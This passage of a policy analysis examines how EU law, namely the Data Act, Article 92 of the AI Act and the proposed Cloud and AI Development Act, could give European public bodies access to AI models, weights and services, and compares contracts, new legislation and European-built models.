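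The definition of "public emergency" would then matter more. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, lists the term among the vague or inconsistent concepts it wants legislators to tighten.

The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The main changes White describes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* concern personal data, cookies and cyber incident reporting. Talks between the institutions can start only when the European Parliament has a position too.

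In June, two parliamentary committees produced a joint draft that would add provisions on oversight of the Data Act, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). *Digital Omnibus*, a page from Sweden's main business lobby, Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament has since paused its negotiations because its largest group, the European People's Party, is split. The original Chapter V remains in force until the institutions agree.

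### Whether an AI model is data

The Act defines data as "any digital representation of acts, facts or information", including compilations. Chapter V applies to any private-sector data, not just the readings from smart devices that much of the rest of the Act covers.

Usage records fit the definition most easily. During an epidemic, a health agency could ask a chatbot's developer how many people in each region asked about a certain symptom each day. The developer might have to count and anonymise the queries, and the Act's compensation rule expressly mentions the cost of such work. Queries from business customers are a harder case. If a hospital's contract forbids the developer to look at or share the hospital's prompts, the developer could reply that it does not control those prompts.

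Stored outputs are probably data as well, because a model's answer is digital information whether or not it is correct. However, a request must concern data that the company controls at the time, and the Act's preamble refers to "existing data". An agency could therefore ask for answers the developer had kept but could not make the developer run the model to produce new ones.

Whether model weights count as data is much less certain. An agency could argue that weights are a compilation of information, since they are numbers that encode patterns from the training text. The developer could respond that the Act defines "digital assets", including applications, separately from data, which suggests that working software is not data. It could also cite a passage in the preamble that excludes information derived through "proprietary, complex algorithms", although this support is weaker because the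 passage mainly concerns data from connected products.

Even if weights are data, a request for them would probably fail. Suppose a cybersecurity agency wanted a developer's best model to find flaws in hospital software during a major attack. Because this is an emergency, a large developer would have to supply the weights free, though they are worth hundreds of millions of euros. The developer could argue that this was out of proportion to the need, and that the agency could use the model through an API instead. If the agency did get the weights, it would have to delete them after the emergency.

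The Act also gives the agency no right to a continuing service. The developer would not have to provide chips, engineers or later versions, or raise the agency's usage limits.

### The power to inspect general-purpose models

The AI Act of 2024 gives the Commission access to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, but only to evaluate them. Models with particularly powerful capabilities count as having "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has such capabilities.

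The Commission's AI Office normally starts by asking the developer for documents and information. It may discuss the model's testing and safeguards with the developer before making this request. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model if the documents do not show whether the developer is complying with the Act. It can also evaluate the model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

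The Commission can then demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights by name, so a developer might argue that testing through an API is enough. The Commission must give reasons for the demand and set a deadline. It can appoint outside experts to evaluate the model, and if they find a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

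A developer that refuses access, intentionally or through negligence, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. American and British pre-release testing, by contrast, depends on developers' consent.

The Commission's power to demand access and the fines for refusing it took effect on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act's duties for general-purpose models. In June 2026, Parliament approved changes meant to simplify compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes these changes as keeping the law's main provisions. The Commission has had its new power for only four months, which is too short to judge how willing it is to use it against a large developer.

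The legal power also does not cover models that a developer is using only for research, development or prototyping before release, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes them. European evaluators may therefore see a model later than evaluators who have a voluntary agreement with the developer.

Article 92 lets the Commission inspect a model, but not use it for public services. An evaluator given access to Claude to measure its hacking ability could not share the account with the Commission's translators or a hospital. The Act has no rule on the price of this access, since the Commission is acting as a regulator. The Commission has to buy access to Claude if its staff want to use it for other work.

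### Buying rules in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would change the conditions for such purchases. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), the Commission wants to address a shortage of data centres and Europe's dependence on a few foreign cloud companies. European providers' share of the region's cloud market was about 29% in 2017 and has fallen since.

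The proposal would have member states assess the risks that dependence poses to their sovereignty. It would also create a common procurement framework. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, a summary of the proposal, describes the framework as a way for public buyers to make informed choices and "leverage their buying power". Ministries that negotiated together could ask for a larger discount than one ministry alone, much as GSA does for American agencies.

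Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) describes four levels of assurance for cloud services and an "open source first" principle for procurement. The firm expects the framework to affect large American cloud companies immediately and considers the principle a structural challenge to businesses that sell proprietary software. The principle's effect on AI would depend heavily on whether "open source" includes models with published weights but secret training data. If it did, an agency might have to consider a model it could run itself before buying access to Claude or ChatGPT.

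Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* confirms that the rules would cover purchases of AI systems as well as cloud services, but warns that they would add to procurement law that is already complex and fragmented. A small town buying a chatbot to answer questions about rubbish collection may spend more on the paperwork than on the chatbot.

Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal. Its procurement rules would govern what public bodies buy, so they would not by themselves oblige a foreign developer to sell. Stricter conditions might reduce the choice of models if some developers decided not to seek European public contracts.

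### Contract, law or European models

Contracts are the quickest way for European governments to get frontier models, and the Data Act strengthens the customer's position. Its rules for cloud services probably cover most paid AI services. Providers must let customers leave with no more than two months' notice and must normally complete the move within 30 days. From January 2027, they may not charge for switching. Customers can take their inputs and outputs, but not material protected by the provider's intellectual property, which may include the weights of a fine-tuned model.

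These rights help customers switch suppliers, but they don't protect a customer whose supplier is forced to cut it off. When the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, no European contract could have made Anthropic ignore the order. A separate copy in a European data centre, like the Pentagon's copy of Claude, might keep running, but the US government could still forbid updates to it.

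A European law could go further and require developers to serve public bodies on the same terms as comparable private customers. The law would be most useful if a developer chose to withdraw for commercial or political reasons, because the EU could threaten its sales across a very large market. It would be much less useful against an American export ban, since the developer would have to break one government's law to obey the other's. Some developers might release their best models late in Europe, or not at all, to avoid the duty. The law would bind European developers most reliably, but they are the suppliers least likely to stop serving European governments.

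If Europe built its own models, it would no longer depend on a foreign developer's permission. This would also be the slowest and most expensive choice, and a model trained in Europe could still need American chips. If the model was clearly worse than its foreign rivals, officials would either do poorer work or keep using the foreign models.

Europe can reduce its risk without matching frontier models. If a foreign service stopped, an open-weight model running in a European data centre could keep a benefits office working, even with somewhat worse answers. Governments could then contract for frontier models for the tasks that need them. The shortage of data centres therefore matters at least as much as the shortage of European models.
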